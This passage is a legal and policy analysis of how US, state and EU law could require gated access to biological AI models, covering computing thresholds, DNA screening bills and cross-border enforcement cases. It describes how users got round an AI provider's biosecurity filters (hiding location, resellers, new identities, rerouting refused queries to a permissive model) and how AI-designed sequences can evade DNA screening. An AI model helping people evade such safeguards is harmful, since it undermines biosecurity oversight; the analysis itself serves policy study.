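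A laboratory might instead download a general-purpose model that exceeds 10^26 operations and train it further on virus data. New York defines a frontier developer by how much computing the person has used, or intends to use, to train the model. A laboratory that adds a small amount of training to someone else's model would probably not qualify, although the modified model might be more dangerous than the original. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

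California's legislators knew that the threshold might exclude dangerous models. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. An earlier draft covered some foundation models below the computing threshold. According to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly (2025), the bill's sponsors addressed opposition by removing those models and a power for the attorney general to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department now sends the legislature yearly recommendations on the definitions.

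A state could add a biological threshold like the one in the 2023 order, but it would also have to extend its law beyond foundation models. It might then have to defend the law against the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump told agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

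### When the EU treats a model as general-purpose

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies to any company that places a covered model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its rules for models cover "general-purpose AI models", which Article 3 defines as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of product.

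The European Commission explained how it reads this definition in guidelines of July 2025. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose computing as a convenient sign of generality and accepted that there would be exceptions. A model above the threshold is outside the definition if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or forecasting the weather. A model that does not meet the rule of thumb can exceptionally fall within the definition if it is general enough.

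The hypothetical company's model exceeds 10^23 operations by a factor of 20 but generates only DNA. To include it, an official could argue that one genome model can predict the effects of mutations, find the boundaries of genes and propose new sequences for bacteria, plants and people, and that other developers could build it into tools for medicine or farming. The company could answer that these are all tasks in one field, like a weather model's many forecasts. The company has the better argument under the current guidelines, but those guidelines do not bind the EU's courts.

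If the model did count as general-purpose, the basic duties would be modest. The company would have to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open licence and publishes its weights and main technical details is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

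### The research exemption

The EU AI Act does not apply to models specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also does not cover research on a model before the developer places the model on the market.

A university that builds a genome model for its own virologists would have a strong claim to the first exemption. A company that sells access to drug firms would have a less certain claim, because its customers would use the model for scientific research but the company is selling a commercial product. If courts read the exemption generously, it could cover many specialised biological models, because only scientists use them. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to use for any purpose would find it harder to argue that research was the sole purpose.

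### Designation as a systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10^25 operations, five times what the hypothetical company used. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, computing, test results and number of users. One item is the type of input and output, with "biological sequences" as the example. This is the best evidence that legislators thought the ability to handle such sequences could be a reason for designation.

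But the Commission can designate only models that are already general-purpose, so the reference to biological sequences may have been meant for a chatbot that can also process DNA. The Commission would have to show first that a genome model has significant generality, and then that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The company could argue that its model cannot write text and so does not match the best chatbots. The Commission could reply that the comparison should concern impact, and that a model able to make an animal virus infect people could affect public health across the EU. That reply is reasonable because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health, but the Commission would still have to show that the model has significant generality.

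The Commission would have a better case against a general-purpose model with strong biological abilities, even one trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. But a laboratory that adds virus data to such a model may avoid a developer's responsibilities. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model usually takes on those responsibilities only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

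### Restrictions and fines since August 2026

A company whose model has systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, gives examples of safety measures, including limiting online access to vetted users and initially withholding the weights from public download. A company may choose other measures if they reduce the risk enough.

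Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, which could mean vetting users. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Because these powers cover European as well as foreign users, they come closer to a general gating power than anything in US export law. The Commission can use them only against general-purpose models, and a recall order cannot retrieve weights people have already downloaded.

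A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, 3% would be €600,000, so the €15 million limit would apply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The table applies each test to the hypothetical company, which used 2 × 10^24 operations and trained only on DNA.

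| Law and test | Condition | Result for the company | Main consequence for a covered developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, biological threshold (revoked) | Over 10^23 operations, mainly biological sequences | Met 20 times over | Reports to the Commerce Department |
| 2023 US order, general threshold (revoked) | Over 10^26 operations | Not met (one-fiftieth) | Reports to the Commerce Department |
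| California SB 53 | Foundation model, over 10^26 operations | Not met | Release reports; published framework if revenue is over $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Not met | Similar duties; owner disclosure if revenue is over $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Not met | Similar duties; yearly audit if revenue is over $500 million |
| EU, general-purpose model | Over 10^23 operations and generates language, or images or video from text | Computing met, output not met; probably outside | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary |
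| EU, presumed systemic risk | General-purpose, over 10^25 operations | Not met (one-fifth) | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
| EU, designated systemic risk | General-purpose, with impact matching the most advanced models | Unlikely, unless the Commission first shows generality | Same; Commission may restrict the model |

### The case against counting operations

Critics say computing thresholds measure the effort that goes into a model rather than its danger. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds fixed in law are likely to fail. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a threshold that selects the right models one year may miss equally capable ones a few years later.

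A stronger objection to computing thresholds is that what a biological model learns depends heavily on its training data. Evo 2's developers left out the viruses that infect people, while the hypothetical company included them and used about the same amount of computing. A computing threshold treats the two models the same. Further training on human viruses, which researchers later did with Evo 2, can also restore some of the missing ability with a tiny share of the original computation.

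Small models can fall below even the biological threshold of 10^23 operations. A model with one billion parameters, trained on one trillion letters of DNA, would need about 6 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^21 operations, roughly one-seventeenth of the threshold. If the training data included many related viruses, the model might predict the effects of viral mutations better than a much larger model trained on DNA of all kinds. A company that trained only on crop genomes, by contrast, could cross the threshold and have to report a model that has little to do with human disease.

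Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that computing does not measure danger directly. AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that computing thresholds work best as a first filter for choosing which models officials should examine more closely. A developer can calculate how much computing a model will use before training begins, but can test for dangerous abilities only once the model exists. The amount of computing is also harder to dispute than what a product is "capable of", the test in BIS's entry for DNA-synthesiser software.

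This defence was written mainly with general-purpose models in mind, and the general-purpose models trained with the most computing tend to be the most capable. It is weaker for specialised models, but it gives some support to the 2023 order's approach. The order required reports and test results from the few developers above a low threshold, so a developer included by mistake had some paperwork to do. A law that required vetting or banned open weights at the same threshold would burden the crop company much more, and officials would need evidence about the particular model to justify that burden.

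Lawmakers could improve the filter by also asking about the training data. A developer knows before training whether its dataset includes viruses that infect people, and can state this nearly as easily as a number of operations. Such a rule would cover the one-billion-parameter virus model and leave out the crop model. It would miss a model if the developer left the viruses out and users later trained it on them. If the weights were public, the developer might never learn of this.

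## Proposed biosecurity statutes in the United States and the EU

Existing AI laws probably don't require a private developer to vet the users of its biological model, so legislators would need to pass a new law to require it. The leading US biosecurity bills of 2026 concern synthetic DNA instead of AI models. A genome model produces only a sequence, and anyone who wants to turn that sequence into a virus must order the DNA from a supplier or make it on a machine. Lawmakers can require checks at that step without regulating AI.

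### Bills on DNA orders

The main Senate bill is S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January 2026. It would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make them, to people in the United States, including foreign companies and private sellers that take no federal money.

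The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules. Sellers would have to check orders against a government list of "sequences of concern" and verify that each customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate purpose. A shared system would look for split orders, in which a customer buys harmless-looking pieces of a dangerous sequence from several companies. Auditors would inspect sellers and test them with simulated attacks at random intervals. The Attorney General could sue violators, and a court could award up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company.

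The bill does not mention AI, and the hypothetical company would have no duties under it because it sells neither DNA nor machines. If the company sold a synthesiser with its model built in, the bill would cover it, but only as a seller of equipment. One section could later lead to a law on models, because it would give the White House science office 90 days to look for gaps in the government's biosecurity powers. The office would then tell Congress which new powers were needed.

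The bill's drafting also needs work, because its enforcement section refers to a grace period in subsection (a)(5)(C), which doesn't exist. A similar cross-reference error led a judge to dismiss the 2018 ricin case under the Select Agent Program.

Two House bills address the same subject. H.R. 10197, introduced on 31 August 2026, aims to improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis and was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). H.R. 3029 passed the House in July 2026 but would create no duties. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation" by supporting voluntary standards.

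Three other Senate bills named by the Congressional Research Service (CRS) deal more directly with AI. S. 4069 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set standards to make biological datasets ready for use in AI. S. 3952 would have NIST develop AI standards and evaluation tools, and also addresses the use of AI to develop biological and other weapons. S. 4363 would add engineered biology to the government's next assessment of biological threats. These measures could help officials decide which models to gate, but CRS does not describe any of them as giving officials the power to require gated access.

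Two further pairs of bills, announced in September 2026, would have the Department of Homeland Security protect biotechnology facilities and genetic data systems as critical infrastructure. According to The Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026), they are meant to keep intruders out of these systems. The bills do not concern customers whom a developer has chosen to serve.

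Any of these bills that has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. That includes H.R. 3029, even though the House has passed it, and the Remote Access Security Act, which would cover foreigners' use of hosted models. Sponsors can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but both chambers would have to start again.

### The November 2026 screening policy

On 5 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the requirements. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA and RNA) with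 software that NIST has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers must refuse any job that the software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A future administration could revise the policy, and NIST will carry out its duties only if funding is available.

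Like NIH's rules on genomic data, the policy binds only people who take federal money. A university biologist with a federal grant who designs a sequence with the hypothetical company's model must order the DNA from a certified supplier, but a chemist at a drug firm with no federal money may order it from anyone. The company has no duties in either case because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, the policy puts responsibility on suppliers and their customers and not necessarily on model developers.

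NTI wants Congress to merge S. 3741 with H.R. 10197 and extend screening to every supplier, and it hopes for a law early in the next Congress. Senator Cotton's office lists the large suppliers Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the supporters of S. 3741. These companies have a commercial reason to want a uniform rule, since a supplier that pays for screening competes with others that do not. Developers that gate their models face similar competition, as Google did when free alternatives to AlphaFold 3 appeared.

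### The EU's biotechnology proposal

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a biotechnology act. It cannot become law until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopt it, and they can amend it first. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists the EU, the UK and New Zealand among the places with DNA screening initiatives that parallel those in the United States.

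A rule on DNA suppliers would leave the EU with the same gap as the United States. The EU AI Act probably does not cover the hypothetical company's model, which generates only DNA and so is not clearly general-purpose. Legislators could close the gap by defining biological AI models separately in a biotechnology law. The law could apply to any company that supplies a covered model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and to both its European and foreign users. Legislators would have to decide whether to copy the AI Act's exemption for models built solely for research, which could exclude many of the models they want to cover.

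### Can DNA screening replace gated models?

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking legislators to make DNA screening compulsory, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that such a rule is practical because governments can check whether suppliers comply, and because most of the burden falls on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers. The AI executives who signed were therefore supporting a rule that would mostly bind other companies, although that does not make it a bad rule.

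Who uses a genome model matters much more because DNA synthesis screening can miss dangerous orders. Screeners look for sequences that resemble known pathogens and toxins, but a biological AI model can propose a sequence that looks different and has the same function. Carter and Butchello describe a study in *Science* that tested whether biological AI tools could disguise sequences well enough to get past screening. Microsoft, working with the biosecurity organisation IBBIS, then put the study's riskier data and tools behind tiered access because they could help someone evade screening.

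S. 3741 would have NIST do research on prototype "sequence-to-function" models, which predict what a piece of DNA does instead of checking which known sequences it resembles, and might therefore catch disguised harmful sequences. But a model that can recognise a new harmful sequence could also help someone search for one, so NIST would need to restrict access to its own models.

Customers could also avoid strict DNA screening rules by ordering from countries with looser ones. According to ChinaTalk, China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers. Gated models and DNA screening therefore work best together, because gating limits who can get a dangerous design and screening limits who can have it made.

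### Proposals aimed at models

Jassi Pannu, a doctor and researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made a more direct proposal in testimony to a House subcommittee in December 2025. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, define the narrow group of biological AI models that could harm society. CAISI would list "capabilities of concern," review the list at least every six months, and develop ways to test models for those capabilities before release.

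CAISI already works with the largest AI companies to test whether chatbots and similar models can help with biological weapons, but Pannu says biological AI models have not had the same attention. A chatbot may increase the number of people who can carry out an attack, whereas a specialised biological model may increase the harm an expert can do. Pannu expects this distinction to weaken as AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, make specialised models easier for non-experts to use.

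Pannu's testimony focuses more on a power to define and test models than on a duty to vet their users. She suggests that if someone builds a general model that can reliably design working viruses, the government might bar its developer from disclosing the code or weights. She describes such a model as a future possibility. Researchers have already used AI-generated genomes to make working viruses that infect bacteria, but a model that could do this for viruses that infect humans would be a much greater concern.

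Carter and Butchello's framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative addresses who should have access to biological AI models. It sorts the models into four risk levels and applies looser rules to hosted access than to access to the full model.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model, including weights | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
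| 2, low | General model of genomes or proteins, with no laboratory tests of its designs | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identified users with a reason to need it | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and checked against new measurements of how variants behave | Identified users with a specific project that needs it | Identified users with a reason to need it |

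The hypothetical company's model resembles the example at level 2, although the human viruses in its training data might put it higher. At level 2, the company could let anyone use a hosted version but would have to check people who wanted the weights. The model's level could rise if a laboratory later showed that its virus designs worked, and the company would then need to impose new checks on people who already had copies. The framework is voluntary, so a statute based on it would need to name someone to decide when a model changes level.

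Pannu and her colleagues would also restrict some new, sensitive data that make models dangerous, such as comprehensive measurements of how mutations change a virus that could cause a pandemic. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, impose stricter controls as the risk rises relative to the benefit. Scientists would work with the most sensitive data inside secure, government-supported computing environments. Controls on new data can't affect the hypothetical company's existing training set, which came from public archives, but they could prevent someone from later improving its model in dangerous ways.

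The fourth idea comes from banking. US banks must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, verify the person's identity and report suspicious activity to the government. DNA suppliers call similar checks "know your customer". This approach suits hosted models because the developer, like a bank, can monitor what customers do over time. A developer that distributes a model's weights can check a customer only once, before sending the file.

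According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had bypassed its biosecurity safeguards, including those meant to block users in certain regions. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. Identity checks might have shown where they were, but someone would still have had to judge whether their work was acceptable.

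### Defining the models and choosing an agency

These proposals provide parts of a statute that could require private companies to vet their users. Lawmakers would first have to define which models the statute covers. Computing thresholds miss small models trained on viral data, and a developer may not know until after training whether its model has a dangerous capability.

Congress could require developers to report whether they trained on data about viruses that infect people or animals, and perhaps any use of data in the upper Biosecurity Data Levels. CAISI would then test the models it considered most likely to be dangerous, and only those with a listed capability would need gated access. The main drawback is that a company would have to wait for the test results before releasing a finished model.

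The six-month reviews that Pannu proposes would keep the definition current but make planning harder for developers. A model that was lawful to publish in March could be covered by September. Congress could exempt weights already published and apply the new rule only to later versions and to anyone who trains the old model further on restricted data. This would leave some dangerous models outside the law, but developers could not comply with a duty to recall them.

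The choice of agency also involves a trade-off. CAISI has technical staff and voluntary relationships with developers, but companies may share less with an office that can punish them. The health department already decides who may handle select agents, using FBI background checks, but few of its inspectors need to know how a genome model works. S. 3741 avoids this problem for DNA by having the Commerce Department write the rules and NIST develop the tests. Congress could do the same for models, with CAISI testing them and another part of the Commerce Department regulating developers. The bill attributes slow policymaking partly to the spread of biosecurity powers among several agencies, so each additional office needs a clear job.

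### Registration or a licence

Under a registration system, a developer tells the agency that it has a covered model, follows standard rules and accepts audits, whereas under a licensing system it must wait for approval. Registration costs less and lets useful models reach scientists sooner, but officials may discover weak access controls only after people have used the model.

That risk is easier to accept for hosted models, because a developer can tighten its checks or switch off access within hours, which it can't do for weights it has sent out. A reasonable statute could therefore require registration for hosting and a licence for sharing weights. If courts treat weights as speech, the licence would face strict constitutional rules on prior restraint, so the agency would need clear criteria and a short deadline for licensing decisions.

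Congress must also decide what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Missed deadlines are common in this field. The November screening policy, for example, came out 15 months late, according to NTI. If applications are approved automatically when the deadline passes, an understaffed office could let dangerous models out without reading them. Automatic refusal would let the same office block publication by doing nothing. Congress could instead give the agency one short extension and require it to ask a court for any more time.

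### Vetting users

A statute should require checks on Americans as well as foreigners, because export controls can already restrict foreign users. Congress could follow the levels in the Carter and Butchello framework. At level 2, a developer would confirm an email address or phone number and check that the user belongs to a relevant institution or group. At level 3, it would also verify the user's identity more rigorously, perhaps through a video call or official identity document, and look for publications or other signs that the user works in science. At level 4, it would check the project itself, for example by reading a grant document or contacting someone else at the institution.

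The cost of checking users grows with their number, whether or not they pay. Suppose the hypothetical company has 4,000 users and spends 30 minutes a year checking each one. That takes 2,000 hours, slightly more than one full-time employee's annual work. At an assumed $60 an hour, the checks cost $120,000 a year, about 3% of the $4 million the company spent on its final training run. A university group that offers a free model to the same number of scientists would pay the same amount but earn nothing from the model.

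A central service could check each scientist once and issue a credential that every developer accepts. This would save time, but a single mistake would give the wrong person access to many models. The service would also hold a register of scientists who work on sensitive subjects. One person interviewed for the framework said some scientists may be reluctant to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

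The law should protect developers who report suspicious users in good faith, as banking law protects banks, so that vetting does not add to their legal risk. Congress would also need to specify who is responsible when an AI agent makes a request. The simplest choice is the person or organisation whose account the agent uses.

### Open weights

The statute also needs a rule on weights, or developers could avoid the gate by publishing them. It could let developers give covered weights only to vetted recipients, which would be easier to defend in court than a complete ban. The developer would keep a list of who had copies, and recipients could not pass them on without permission. At levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello recommend a ban on further sharing, with a signed agreement instead of a click-through one. They also suggest letting scientists use the weights in a protected computing environment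 that prevents downloads.

Some scientists could no longer inspect and adapt the model on their own computers. Many journals also require authors to make their data and tools openly available, so a developer that obeyed the law might have trouble publishing its work. The statute could direct the agency to set up a quick way for reviewers, and for researchers who want to reproduce a result, to get access to the weights.

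A rule on weights must also address training data and code. If the company withholds its weights but publishes everything needed to retrain the model, a rival with about $4 million can rebuild it. Congress could forbid developers to publish the code together with a ready-made training set, although the sequences would still be in public archives. Controlling new measurements of dangerous viruses would be more effective, because those are much harder for a rival to replace.

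Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing AI models, already lets developers require registration before a download. Congress could also require such sites to remove covered weights when the agency asks. Some copies would remain on file-sharing networks, as the 3D-printed gun files did, but fewer people would find them by accident.

### Appeals and penalties

S. 3741 gives customers no way to appeal when a DNA supplier wrongly refuses them. A gating statute needs an appeal process, because reviewers will make mistakes and a refusal can end a research project. Carter and Butchello report concern that tests of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A laboratory in Kampala may have a good reason to study a virus but no entry in a grant database and an unfamiliar website.

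The statute could require the developer to give written reasons for refusing an applicant access, and let the applicant appeal to an independent reviewer, who would have to decide within 30 days. Detailed reasons might teach a dishonest applicant what to change next time, so the reviewer could see the full reasons while the applicant received a shorter version, provided it was still detailed enough for the applicant to correct a mistake.

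Penalties should reflect the size of the developer. S. 3741's maximum penalty of $750,000 is less than a fifth of the cost of the hypothetical company's final training run and would barely affect a large AI company. The EU AI Act's much higher limits would worry a large company but could put a university spin-off out of business. Congress could cap penalties at a percentage of revenue for companies and at a lower fixed amount for non-profits and small laboratories.

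Criminal penalties are best limited to people who knowingly give covered weights to someone who has not passed the checks, or who lie to get access. A developer that followed the rules but was deceived by a good forgery should have a defence. Without one, nervous developers would refuse anyone whose documents looked unusual, including the laboratory in Kampala.

### Outbreaks, small laboratories and developers abroad

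The most serious objection is that gated access could slow the response to an outbreak. Vaccine developers use some of the riskiest models to understand a new virus, and they may need access within hours. NIH's data committees can take months, but Google's target of a few days for the AlphaFold 3 weights suggests that approval need not take that long. Regulators could approve public health laboratories before an emergency, much as S. 3741 would allow faster checks for institutions with good records.

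Early approval would not help a hospital that had no need for such a model until the virus reached its city. The statute could let the health secretary authorise temporary hosted access for such a hospital after a basic identity check, with full checks to follow within two weeks. A malicious person might exploit the confusion, but the host could limit requests and log each one. The secretary should not release weights on the same terms, because nobody could withdraw them when the emergency ended.

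Small laboratories would struggle with the costs even in normal times. Some organisations in the Carter and Butchello case studies cited hosting fees, legal fees and staff time to check users. Academic groups often don't budget for these, and the student who runs a model may leave after a year. A shared platform with standard contracts would spare them much of this work if a funder paid for it. A US national laboratory could run one, though some foreign scientists might not trust it with their names or research plans.

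Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Hopkins identifies regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator, as a challenge for DNA screening. A company with a compliance department can afford paperwork that would ruin a smaller rival, so it may not object to extensive reporting requirements. A narrow definition of covered models is the best protection for small developers, because it would exempt most of them from the paperwork.

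Developers could also move abroad. S. 3741 would address this problem for DNA by covering anyone who sells to people in the United States, so foreign suppliers would have to comply or lose their American customers. Hopkins argues that access to the US market could lead suppliers around the world to adopt screening without a treaty. A gating statute could apply the same rule to companies that sell access to biological AI models. A matching EU law would make avoiding the rule very expensive, because developers would have to give up both markets.

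This pressure works only on developers that want customers. A non-profit institute that moves to a country without such a law and posts its weights for free has no American sales to lose, and people in the United States can still download them. ChinaTalk also notes that Chinese AI developers publish their models more often, which makes safeguards harder to enforce. A ban on downloading such weights would be hard to enforce against individual Americans and would not stop users elsewhere.

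## Punishing a violation committed in another country

A government can fine or prosecute a domestic developer that breaks a gating law, but it is much harder to punish someone abroad who lies to get access, passes on a copy, or uses a leaked one. No court appears to have heard such a case about a biological AI model. Recent cases over an AI service, chip-design software and health records involved similar conduct, and their outcomes suggest which penalties work across a border.

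### Scientists who got round Anthropic's blocks

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for research that could also help someone make a biological weapon. The users evaded controls meant to keep out people in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service by hiding their location or identity, and some bought access through resellers.

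The largest case involved a platform that served dozens of life scientists from civilian and military institutions. In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus spread more easily. Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days and later used accounts under new identities. It also changed its platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to another developer's more permissive model.

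In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on bird flu, but the filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimates gave mainly clerical help. The filters did less in the other three cases, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons and the research in those cases also had plausible medical uses. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users, which are a form of gated access.

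Anthropic banned several of the accounts for breaking its Supported Regions Policy, a company rule, and named no law that the scientists had broken. It also withheld their names, institutions and countries because it thought identifying them could endanger them. The physician Céline Gounder commented that there are no legal guardrails against such use (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). She is right that no law required Anthropic to vet these users, but some laws might still apply to what the scientists did.

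The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms is not enough to violate the Act, but that a company can violate it by continuing to use a site after the owner has expressly withdrawn permission. On that reasoning, an operator who returned after a ban would have a weaker defence than a scientist who only ignored a regional restriction. Prosecutors would still have to find the operator and bring them to the United States.

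Export control would probably not have helped. The Commerce Department's letter restricting two Claude models came in June, after most of these bans, and the biology cases did not involve those models. If Claude had given a foreign researcher technology for a listed toxin, Anthropic, as the exporter, would have needed a licence. BIS can also penalise a foreigner who causes or helps someone else to break the rules, but the company would be much easier to reach. US sanctions would also be easier to enforce against the company, which can face civil penalties even if it did not know its customer was in an embargoed country.

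The scientists' own governments had little reason to act, since several of the projects had state support. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts in a 30-day search for activity linked to institutions of hostile states, and most were ordinary civilian science.

### Who paid in the Cadence case

Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes chip-design software, sold its products to the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university, through a Chinese subsidiary. The university has been on BIS's Entity List since 2015 for its part in building supercomputers used in nuclear weapons work. According to DLA Piper (2025), the subsidiary sold it more than $45 million of hardware, software and chip designs between 2015 and 2020, under the name of a front organisation. Some of the subsidiary's employees knew who the real customer was. They also supplied Phytium,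 a chip company close to the university, without the necessary licences.

In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy. Export Compliance Daily's *Cadence Pleads Guilty, Fined for Illegal Chip Design Tech Exports to China* (2025) reports penalties of $95 million from BIS and $118 million from the Justice Department. The agencies counted some payments towards both settlements, and the Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) gives the final total as more than $140.6 million, about three times the value of the sales to the university. Cadence also agreed to two audits of its export compliance and expected three years of probation.

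Sources differ on the number of illegal exports to the university. The Justice Department's case page gives at least 59, while court papers quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025) give at least 56. BIS's total of 61 violations also includes other sales.

Cadence, the American parent company, paid the penalty for violations by its staff in China. Neither the university nor Phytium was a party to the settlement, and fining Cadence could not recover the software they had already received. The penalty may still prevent later sales, because any company with a Chinese subsidiary now has a reason to check who its staff are dealing with. A developer that distributes model weights through a foreign branch or reseller would have the same reason.

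ECRA allows a civil penalty of up to $300,000 per violation (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Each wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. If the hypothetical company sold its weights without a licence to a military institute on the Entity List for $2 million, the civil limit would be $4 million, about the cost of the final training run. If the company gave the weights away, the limit might be only $300,000, unless BIS could show that they had a market price.

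### Cutting off a foreign buyer

BIS can punish foreign companies more directly by denying them export privileges. A denial order bars the named party from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and bars everyone else from supplying that party with items covered by the EAR. BIS can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without first proving its case at a hearing, and can renew it.

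Such an order can severely damage a company that depends on American products. In April 2018 BIS denied export privileges to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for breaking a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE relied on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board, and BIS lifted the order the next month. BIS did not have to go to court to collect the money, because ZTE needed the chips.

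The Entity List works in a similar way but usually leaves open the possibility of a licence. A committee of officials from several departments can add a foreign party without a conviction if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the party is acting against US security or foreign policy. Exporters then need a licence to supply most listed parties with anything subject to the EAR, including ordinary products that anyone else could buy freely. A listing would quickly disrupt the work of a virology institute that depends on American sequencing machines and laboratory supplies.

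A listing carries no fine or asset freeze for the foreign party, and it works only if sellers know who the buyer is. Cadence's subsidiary kept supplying a listed university that was buying under another name for five years. A listing also does not stop an institute from downloading published weights.

US export law also covers some goods made abroad, either because they contain more than a set share of controlled American parts or software or because they were made with American technology. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate paid BIS $300 million for supplying the Chinese telecoms company Huawei with drives it had made outside the United States using equipment covered by these rules. Like Cadence, Seagate had business in the United States that it needed to keep.

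The AI Diffusion Rule would have applied the same approach to the weights of the most powerful closed models, but BIS has repealed it. Even if BIS revived the rule and lowered its threshold, it could enforce the rule only against a developer that still needed American chips or customers.

### UK Biobank records on a Chinese shopping site

In April 2026 the charity UK Biobank found some of the data on its 500,000 volunteers for sale on a Chinese consumer site owned by Alibaba. The records did not include names, addresses or National Health Service numbers. Alibaba removed the listings with support from the British and Chinese governments, and the charity was told that nobody had bought the data, according to its chief executive (Collins, in *A message to our participants*).

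The data came from researchers whom the charity had approved. In its June report, UK Biobank (2026) traced one case to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and the China-Japan Union Hospital, and another to Tongji Hospital. The lead researcher at Tongji said that a temporary employee who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's account to enter the charity's research platform and export the data. In April, Lord Vallance, a government minister, had told the House of Lords that three institutions were responsible, including Second Xiangya Hospital (Parallel Parliament, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026). The two accounts together suggest that at least four institutions were responsible.

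Collins called the sale a clear breach of the contract the institutions had signed. UK Biobank banned the institutions and individuals responsible but mentions no fine or prosecution in its account of the review, and none appears to have followed by December 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that China protects personal information in accordance with the law. Illegally selling personal information is a crime in China, but prosecutors would first have to decide whether records without names count as personal information.

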